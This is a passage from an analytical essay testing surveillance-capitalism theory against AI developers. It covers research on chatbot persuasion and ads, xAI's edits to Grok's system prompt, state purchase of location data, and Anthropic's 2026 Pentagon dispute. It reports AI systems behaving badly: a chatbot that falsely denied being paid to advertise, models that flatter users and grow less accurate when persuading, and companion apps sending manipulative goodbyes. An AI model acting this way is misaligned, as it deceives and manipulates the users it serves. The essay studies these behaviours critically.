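Zuboff's theory fits Meta best, because Meta's assistant supplies data to an advertising business that already had everything else the theory describes. The theory also fits Google's search products, but Google sells cloud computing and subscriptions too, and it had kept ads out of the Gemini app. OpenAI has built surplus, prediction and auction into two of its plans, but they bring in very little of its revenue. If advertising grows as OpenAI hopes, the theory will fit the company much better in 2030 than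 it does now.

The theory of surveillance capitalism fits Anthropic only marginally. Anthropic collects conversations by default and trains on them, but it sells a service to the people and businesses who use it. If the theory counted every commercial use of data as surveillance, it would cover Anthropic but would no longer explain why an advertising company behaves differently from a company that sells software, which was its main achievement.

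Paid services raise concerns that the theory wasn't designed to address. A business that builds its work around Claude may be unable to leave when the price rises or the rules change, even if Anthropic never looks at its data. The customer may also be an employer whose staff use the service, and the business versions of ChatGPT and Claude can let the employer retrieve their conversations. The developer has no need to predict what those employees will do, but their manager can see what they asked, how long a task took them and which parts of the job the model can now do alone. Zuboff studied conflicts of this kind over office computers in the 1980s, before surveillance capitalism existed.

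## Can AI developers change what people believe and do?

A company can be very good at predicting what people will do without being able to change it. eBay used to pay search engines to show its advertisement whenever someone typed "eBay". People often clicked on these advertisements, so anyone forecasting clicks would have predicted many. In 2012 the economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis had eBay stop buying them on Microsoft's and Yahoo's search engines. The site kept 99.5 percent of the clicks, because people used the ordinary free link instead.

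Zuboff claims that firms shape behaviour as well as predict it, and experiments like this one are the best test of that claim.

### Small effects on very many people

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported the results for 689,003 people, who didn't know about the experiment. Those who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. The smallest effect was a thousandth of a standard deviation, too small for any user to notice. The researchers argued that at Facebook's scale this still meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day (quoted in *Everything we know about Facebook's secret mood manipulation experiment*).

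Facebook has tested whether it can increase voter turnout. On the day of the 2012 presidential election, it put a banner above most American adults' news feeds with a reminder to vote, a link for finding a polling place and a list of friends who had said they had voted. Most users could also see stories in their feeds about friends who had voted. One percent of users got neither the banner nor the stories. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, matched 15 million users to public voting records. They estimated that the banner and the stories together raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44), and that each close friend who got the banner raised a person's chance of voting by another 0.1 points. They credit the experiment with 270,000 extra votes in total, two thirds of them from friends of the people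 it reached directly.

Facebook treated users alike whatever their politics. If it had instead reminded only one candidate's supporters to vote, in a state where 1.5 million of them used the site, it would have directly added about 3,600 votes. That would have been enough to reverse the result in Florida in 2000, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes, but not in Wisconsin in 2016, which Donald Trump won by almost 23,000. Facebook would have needed to know little about people beyond which party they supported.

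Changing whom people vote for is harder than reminding them to vote. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choices in general elections. *On or off topic?* summarises their explanation, that voters have already heard so many arguments that one more hardly matters. Hunt Allcott and colleagues worked with Meta to remove political advertisements from the feeds of tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users for six weeks before the 2020 election. They detected no effect on turnout, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates.

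A campaign's average effect can hide its effect on the people it targets, according to *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues studied two million voters and found that an $8.9 million online campaign against Trump in 2020 did not change overall turnout. But they estimated that it raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among likely Joe Biden supporters and lowered it by 0.3 points among likely Trump supporters. This makes Zuboff's suspicion about the 2016 "deterrence" campaign more plausible, though these effects are far smaller than the seven-point fall in Black turnout she cites.

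The boldest claims were about targeting people by personality. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, said it could fit political messages to each voter's personality. Felix Simon, who studies AI and society at Oxford, writes in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that later research has largely debunked such claims. The best evidence for personality targeting is a 2017 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues, who wrote different Facebook advertisements for extraverts and introverts. A beauty retailer sold up to 50 percent more when the advertisement matched the viewer's personality. *Data-Driven Computational Social Network Science* calls this an efficient way to influence decisions. But only 390 of the 3.1 million people who saw the retailer's advertisements bought anything. Facebook's software also helped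 choose who saw each advertisement, so the groups may have differed in ways other than personality.

Zuboff is therefore right that a platform can change what people feel and do without their noticing, and that could matter in a very close election. But the effects on each person were tiny and nothing like detailed control over individuals. Facebook produced the 270,000 extra votes by showing a visible banner to nearly everyone.

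### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Unlike a banner advertisement, a chatbot can answer a person's objections. Before the 2024 US election, researchers had chatbots argue for one of the candidates. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and supporters of opposition parties in Canada and Poland moved by up to ten points in similar experiments. About one in 25 American participants changed how they said they would vote, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). David Rand, one of the senior researchers, said the effects were three to four times those of a standard political advertisement (Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026)). *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that recent models were more persuasive than campaign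 advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the least.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of why chatbots persuade. 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 models, and rated it again. The average persuasive conversation moved their ratings by 9.4 points.

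Some models received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, or were trained on earlier conversations labelled with participants' age, gender, party and similar facts. Across all methods, this personalisation added 0.43 points, about a twentieth of the average effect, and no method added more than one point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added about 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. OpenAI's training choices made a larger difference, with a gap of 3.5 points between two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size but trained differently after pretraining.

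The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, it chose the reply with the highest predicted effect from at least 12 candidates. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model, which can run on a good laptop, from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o. The second model forecasts human behaviour, much like Zuboff's prediction products, but its forecasts depend mostly on how other people reacted, so Viljoen's horizontal relations describe it better than the idea of a firm that knows your inner life.

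The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The newer version of GPT-4o got 62 percent of its factual claims right when told to use information, compared with 78 percent otherwise. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions shifted people's views by an estimated 15.9 points, and nearly 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have caused the increase in persuasion, since telling one model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. Models that make many claims apparently get more of them wrong.

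Other studies mostly agree that personal information adds little. Argyle (2025) found that neither tailoring AI messages to the individual nor letting people discuss them with the AI was much more persuasive than one generic message, so the advantage of conversation isn't certain either. Ben Tappin and colleagues reported in 2023 that choosing a message based on one trait, such as party, could help, but that adding more traits did not. However, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had GPT-4 debate several hundred people and found that it clearly outperformed human opponents when it knew basic facts about the other person, such as age, education and politics, but had no reliable advantage when it didn't.

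None of these experiments gave a model years of someone's private conversations, and such detailed knowledge might aid persuasion more than a list of traits does. Data can also help a persuader choose whom to approach and when, even if it does little to improve the argument.

### Better than champions, for a while

Some of the same researchers tested AI against skilled persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, were paid to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, but the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. The models also beat professional door-to-door fundraisers by 5.9 points.

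The models' advantage came from speed and volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

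In a final experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to Claude raised donations by 21 pence and talking to a fundraiser raised them by 7 pence. The money was real, but the amount was small and people had just received it.

The effects had mostly worn off when the researchers contacted participants again. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's remaining effect was still distinguishable from zero, which is unusual for a single conversation of about 14 minutes. A new donation decision about four and a half months later showed no effect. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after one month.

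### Eight weeks of secret persuasion

People in these studies were paid to have a conversation that they knew was about a political issue. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to what critics of the developers fear. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three versions of a chatbot for two months. One version argued against the user's own view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing this. The other two were ordinary chatbots, but users of one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

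The covert version moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a long political argument. The covert version's smaller effect may be partly because a model that persuades by producing dozens of claims can't fit them into a passing remark about taxes while it helps someone write a cover letter.

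The gap between 1 and 21 points would probably shrink with time, because the open conversation came last and its effect had less time to fade. If that effect faded as fast as in the 2026 study of experts, about 3 points would remain after several months.

A shift of one percentage point could still matter to a developer. If 50 million voters used its chatbot, half a million more of them would give the answer the developer wanted. But the developer would have to keep the campaign secret for months from its own staff and from outside researchers who test its models.

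Persuasion also works less well when it is disclosed. In a study reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people discussed one of 60 British policy positions with a persuasive chatbot. A simple label made little difference, but telling people that the chatbot meant to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 issues, by at least two points on each. A developer that wants to change political opinions therefore has to choose between hints that have very little effect and open arguments that people can avoid or distrust.

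### Advertisements inside the answer

Shoppers are easier to influence than voters, because they often have no firm preference and have asked for a recommendation. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that guessed each user's interests and personality from the conversation and worked product placements into its answers. The researchers gave 179 people a version with no advertisements, hidden advertisements or labelled ones, running on either GPT-3.5 or the more capable GPT-4o.

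Between 67 and 88 percent of the people shown advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer realised they were seeing advertising. Some mistook the links for references. People rated GPT-4o's answers as more credible and helpful with hidden advertisements than with none. About half of those shown labelled advertisements did not notice the label. When the researchers revealed the advertising, many participants called it manipulative. One had asked the chatbot whether anyone was paying it to advertise, and it had said no.

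This study is better evidence about what people notice than about what they buy. Twenty-seven people asked the chatbot about an advertised product and seven clicked on a link, but nobody had to choose or pay for anything. Each version had only about 30 users. All the advertisements were personalised, so the study can't show whether personalisation made them more effective.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured choices by asking 2,012 regular readers to pick an e-book to keep, after secretly marking a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Someone choosing at random would therefore have picked a sponsored book 20 percent of the time.

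| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

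Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no reliable difference. The large increase came when the model itself recommended the sponsored books, which required no profile of the user beyond the conversation. The warning and labels reduced the effect by less than six points, and this reduction was not statistically significant.

The participants don't seem to have felt cheated. They could exchange the book for a dollar, and people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept them fell by only about five percentage points. But the book was free, and people might resist a chatbot more when making a larger purchase, such as a car.

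These results bear on how OpenAI advertises. Its ordinary advertisements appear below ChatGPT's answers, which resembles the weak arrangement in the second row of the table. Its Sponsored Agents, which talk to users on a brand's behalf, are closer to the labelled persuasion in the fourth row. OpenAI's promise to keep advertising out of ChatGPT's own answers is therefore very valuable to users, if the company keeps it.

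### Deciding what the model says to everyone

An AI developer can influence what people read without an advertiser or any data about a user, because it decides how its model answers everyone. It does this partly by choosing the examples and ratings that the model learns from in training. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published long statements of how their models should behave, and they use these in training. Both companies want their models to be even-handed on contested political questions. They still have to decide which questions are contested, because a model that gave equal time to the claim that vaccines cause autism would mislead people.

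The quickest method is the system prompt, instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation and that users normally can't see. In February 2025, users discovered that the system prompt for xAI's Grok included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the line and said an employee had added it without permission. In May, Grok began answering questions about baseball or software with remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk had often raised. xAI blamed another unauthorised change and started publishing the instructions.

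In July, after Musk complained about Grok's answers, xAI instructed it to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler in public posts. xAI deleted the line about political incorrectness and apologised, saying that an update had accidentally brought back some old instructions. Musk also objected that month when Grok named misinformation as a leading threat to Western civilisation, and the next day it named low birth rates instead. The New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that by July 11 xAI's changes had moved its answers to the right on more than half.

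The changes took only a few lines of text and affected all of Grok's users at once. xAI didn't need behavioural surplus. The case shows that a developer can control a model's output, but not that this changes what users believe, since nobody measured whether their opinions changed. The changes were also so crude that users noticed them within days. A gradual change in training would be much harder to detect, because nobody can read a model's parameters as they can read a list of instructions.

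Models can also have a political slant that nobody intended. In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats thought most models leaned left on many of the questions. Yujin Potter and colleagues tested whether such a slant affects voters by having 935 registered voters discuss the 2024 candidates with three models that had no instructions to persuade them. Biden's lead in the group grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points over five exchanges. People rarely have such conversations on their own, but this experiment comes closer than most to measuring the everyday influence of a chatbot's default answers.

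Control over models would matter even if every campaign could use them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Suppose a town is voting on a tax break for a data centre, and both sides use the same company's model to talk to residents. If the model writes excellent arguments for the tax break and bland ones against it, the company has taken a side without contacting any voters. This would count as epistemic interference, a term from the safety literature.

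### Relying on a chatbot and growing attached to it

People may follow a chatbot's advice even when they have good reason to doubt it. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when it appeared to come from a bank with a disclosed interest in the sale. Human advisers had less effect, even though they had a financial incentive to persuade.

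A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. Training models on users' approval can accidentally encourage this flattery, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

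Emotional attachment may give a developer more influence over some users. Olof-Ors and Smit (2025), in *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust*, argue that chatbots that act like people serve surveillance capitalism because people tell a companion more than they would tell a search engine. They also expect people to be less keen on regulating a company if they think of its product as a friend. When the companion app Replika removed erotic conversation in 2023, some users said the change had "lobotomised" their partners.

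Olof-Ors and Smit make a conceptual argument and don't measure how attachment affects anyone's decisions. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School came closer in 2025. They found that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as ones that expressed hurt or hinted at a secret. In experiments, such messages increased chatting after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Some people stayed because they were curious or annoyed, so longer use doesn't prove affection.

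Attachment can also give users some power over the developer. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, people who were fond of the older model's manner protested, and OpenAI restored it for subscribers within days. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again six months later. A developer could go further and use this kind of attachment to sell a product or promote a candidate, but there is little experimental evidence so far on how well that would work.

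### From one conversation to a whole society

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence outside experiments that AI's persuasive skill is changing anything on a large scale. Campaigns and their supporters spent more than $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections, up from about $50,000 in 2024, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. More than 90 percent of the money supported Republicans (NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026)), but the Democrats won easily. The advertisements were mostly videos, many of them absurd, so the result is weak evidence of whether AI can persuade people in conversation. The Republicans might also have done even worse without the advertisements.

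Reaching people is the main obstacle for a campaign. Chen, Kalla and colleagues distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). They estimate that a chatbot could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaign methods, but that doing this on a large scale would be much harder because few people will sit through the conversation. Simon likewise argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be difficult.

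This is less of an obstacle for a large developer, because people come to it with their own questions. Marketplace reports that voters ask chatbots about candidates and that campaigns now edit their websites and other public pages to improve the answers. A candidate for a transit board near Denver created profiles for his opponents on an election website because chatbots didn't recognise that the race existed. Developers still decide how their models use the information that campaigns put online.

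A widely used chatbot with a consistent slant could plausibly shift votes by about as much as Fox News did. The channel reached some American towns several years before others, mostly for reasons to do with local cable companies. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared towns with and without the channel and estimated that it raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between 1996 and 2000. Fox had no information about its individual viewers and showed everyone the same programmes. However, its viewers watched a great deal of political news, while most people use a chatbot mainly for other things.

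The most convincing evidence would come from a developer that changed how its model answered political questions for a random group of users, kept the change in place for months, and compared their later opinions and voting records with those of other users. Facebook's 2012 experiment shows that such a study is possible, but it would mean influencing people without telling them, which caused an outcry over the emotional contagion study. A less intrusive option would be for developers to let independent researchers see how often people ask about politics and how the answers have changed. Researchers could then track the opinions of regular users before and after a sudden change, such as Grok's in July 2025, and compare them with the opinions of people who use other chatbots.

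## What happens when states use the developers' data and models?

A government can arrest people, which a company can't do even if it can influence what they believe. A government can also buy, demand or borrow the information companies hold about people. Critics of the data economy and AI safety researchers come closest to agreeing on this issue, because both fear a state that combines force with detailed knowledge of everyone it governs.

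### The fusion scenario

Zuboff's history of this danger begins with the September 11 attacks in 2001. Blue Labyrinths (2026) points out that she borrows the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's idea of a "state of exception", in which a government suspends ordinary legal protections because of an emergency. In her view, the attacks led to the suspension of privacy protections, which suited both Google and the security agencies.

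In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents showing that the agency used legal orders to obtain users' communications from Google, Facebook, Microsoft and others under a programme called PRISM. The NSA also intercepted data travelling between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad, according to *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT. Google responded by encrypting those connections, so the companies were not simply the state's partners.

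Zuboff thinks the 2024 presidential election brought the companies and the state together. In *Notes from the New Frontier of Power*, she describes a "fusion scenario" in which the companies put their information and wealth at the service of state power, and in return the state lets them keep taking data and protects them from laws at home and abroad. In January 2025, for example, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would work with Trump to push back on governments that regulate American companies.

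The bargain is less complete than she suggests. For instance, Trump's Justice Department kept asking a court to break up Google's advertising business. But a state doesn't need an alliance with technology companies to use commercial data, because it can buy the data.

### Buying data instead of getting a warrant

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to get a week of someone's location records from a phone company. No federal statute clearly stops an agency from buying similar records from a data broker. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in January 2021 that it had been buying location data from American phones for two and a half years, and that its analysts needed only internal approval to search it. The agency considers *Carpenter* a narrow ruling that doesn't cover purchases.

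ACLU and CDT give several other examples in their filing. US Special Operations Command bought a product that lets its user draw a shape on a map, see which phones were inside it and follow one of them elsewhere. X-Mode paid app developers to include its code and sold location data from their apps, including a popular Muslim prayer app, to the military. The NSA bought records of internet traffic that can reveal which websites people visit. ACLU and CDT are arguing for one side, but much of this evidence comes from the agencies' own letters and memos.

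The office that oversees US intelligence has observed that the government would never have been allowed to make billions of people carry tracking devices, but that smartphones have had this effect anyway. This strongly supports Zuboff's claim that private data collection adds to state power. But the companies that sell this data to governments are mostly little-known brokers, not AI developers. Governments usually get developers' own records by legal order. In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known federal warrant requiring OpenAI to provide data about a ChatGPT user.

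### From a nameless phone to a named person

Removing names from location records does little to protect people. A government agency might buy a month of records for every phone in a city, each with a device code, a time and a place but no name. If one phone is at a certain house at night and at a hospital on weekdays, the agency can check property records and the hospital's staff directory and find only one likely owner, a nurse. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the records of 1.5 million phone users and found that four points in place and time were enough to single out 95 percent of them.

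The nurse's phone was also at a mosque on Fridays, at an immigration lawyer's office twice and at a demonstration. Browsing records linked to the same phone show she has been reading about asylum and depression. She has criticised the police in public posts. A language model can read all this and write a one-page summary of who she is, whom she meets and what she believes.

Ordinary software could already find where a phone is at night. Analysts used to have to compile the rest of a person's profile themselves, because the records come in different formats and many are prose. An agency could therefore profile a few hundred suspects but not a whole city.

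A rough calculation shows how much that limit mattered. If 260 million American adults each wrote 1,000 words of posts and messages a day, they would produce about 95 trillion words a year. A person who reads 250 words a minute for a full working year gets through about 26 million, so reading everything would take about 3.6 million analysts. If a model could read a million words for a dollar, reading everything would cost $95 million a year, a small fraction of the more than $70 billion that US intelligence agencies spend annually.

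The model would make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of those adults as dangerous, that would be 2.6 million innocent people. Even if there were 10,000 real plotters and it flagged them all, only about one in 260 of the people flagged would be guilty. The ACLU and CDT count at least 12 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after relying on mistaken face recognition. Such errors are a problem for a government that wants to catch terrorists, but not for one that mainly wants people to be afraid.

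### A state that needs fewer watchers

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people in 1989, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and had well over 150,000 informants. Surveillance therefore depended on the cooperation of many people, any of whom could look away, warn a friend or quit.

AI safety researchers worry that a government could soon do without most of the people it needs to carry out surveillance. They have the same concern about AI-enabled coups, but surveillance requires no robots and much of the technology already exists. Amodei warned in his January 2026 essay that AI could "detect pockets of disloyalty forming, and stamp them out before they grow". Automated surveillance is also harder to expose because fewer people are involved who could reveal it. The public learned about the NSA's programmes because Snowden, one of the people working on them, decided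 to talk.

Zuboff explains why the records exist, and the safety researchers explain how a state could use all of them without hiring large numbers of people to read them. A government would still need people to act on what it learned, at least until machines could also carry out arrests.

### How Chinese police and AI firms helped each other

The best evidence that a state and its AI firms can strengthen each other comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined news-based records of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found that local governments bought more facial-recognition software and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

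Police buy the most facial recognition where they expect unrest, so it is hard to tell whether the purchases reduced it. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects protests but not past purchases. Weather that usually brings people onto the streets led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than in places that had bought less. These places may have differed in other ways, and local censorship could have kept some protests out of the news, so the evidence is only suggestive.

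The firms benefited as well. In the two years after winning a government contract, they produced about 49 percent more software products than before, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. In related work, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that contracts giving firms access to more government surveillance data led to more commercial software. Here the state's data also helped the companies, whereas Zuboff mostly describes data flowing from companies to the state.

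The study concerns an older technology, facial recognition. Firms in the 2010s needed video of faces, and the police had an enormous amount of it. Language-model developers need text and compute, and they have many other customers. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the US Department of Defense was worth up to $200 million over two years, about 0.2 percent of the company's revenue at its mid-2026 rate. A developer in that position can afford to refuse a government contract, as Anthropic did in 2026.

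### Anthropic against the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

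In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that some surveillance, such as buying records of Americans' movements and browsing, is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. He also said that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might one day be vital to national defence.

These limits are narrower than they may sound. Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, which gives people outside the United States little reassurance. The ACLU and CDT cite a press report that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools on data that is collected under the foreign intelligence surveillance law and includes many Americans' communications.

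The Pentagon held that the law and elected leaders, not a supplier, should set the limits. Its negotiator, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, it is the best argument for his side, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to approve an exception.

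On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise, he would either label the company a supply chain risk, implying that Claude was a danger to national security, or compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, implying that Claude was essential.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell to the military and provide much of Anthropic's compute. Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk on March 3, under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing, "I think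 we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. The law at issue in that case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and the court found no sign of either. Once the Pentagon has a copy of Claude, Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or see what people ask it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The judge added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

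On September 25 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second law, two to one. That law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. The question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the opinion quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not the company's public statements.

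Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful terms the government disliked. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) similarly argues that a seller of ordinary business software might qualify as a risk if it can cut off customers who don't pay.

The rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. The California court's permanent injunction still blocks the broader measures, while the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and contracts (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably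 agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending when he wrote on November 20.

### What other developers accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Fortune (2026) reported that Google and xAI have also accepted use for "any lawful purpose". The published or leaked terms differ in who can enforce the limits.

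| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement | Google's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | All lawful uses except two | All lawful purposes | Any lawful purpose |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No deliberate surveillance, including with purchased data | Not intended for mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control where law or policy requires a human | Not intended for use "without appropriate human oversight and control" |
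| Developer's means of enforcement | The contract alone | Its own cloud, filters and security-cleared staff; can end the contract | No veto; must help adjust filters when asked |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argues that its terms protect people better than Anthropic's earlier contract did. The model runs only in the cloud, so OpenAI can check how the Pentagon uses it and keep it out of weapons that need software on board. This is a good argument, because Anthropic's restrictions depended on the Pentagon's honesty. OpenAI also says the agreement holds the Pentagon to current surveillance and weapons rules even if they later change.

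OpenAI strengthened the surveillance clause on March 2, after public criticism, by adding the words about purchased data, and said that the NSA would need a separate agreement. EFF, the digital rights group, objects to the word "deliberate", because agencies often rely on data about Americans that they say they collected incidentally. An agency could buy a worldwide set of phone records to look for foreigners and find millions of Americans in it. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that the agreement doesn't permit the analysis of bulk data on Americans bought from brokers, according to *Two quotes from the OpenAI DoW AMA*. If the Pentagon reads the clause the same way, OpenAI obtained much of what Anthropic had asked for on surveillance.

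eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that Google's terms with the Pentagon state what the model is "not intended for" but give Google no right to veto lawful decisions. Tom's Hardware adds that Google must help modify its safety settings at the government's request. Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal. In 2018, staff protests had made Google give up Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, but this time the company's leaders went ahead. Employees' refusal therefore had less effect at Google than eight years earlier, even though AI had not yet replaced them.

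### Should a company be able to refuse a government?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions, which he said belong to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026) makes the argument more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a supplier of essential military technology shouldn't reserve control over lawful uses.

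People who dislike this administration have reasons to take the argument seriously. A developer that can refuse to help with surveillance could also refuse to help a government investigate tax evasion or monopolies, including the developer's own, and voters can't remove its chief executive. Zuboff objected when Apple and Google overruled European governments on contact-tracing software, even though their design protected privacy. Someone who shares her objection can't defend Anthropic just by saying it had a good reason.

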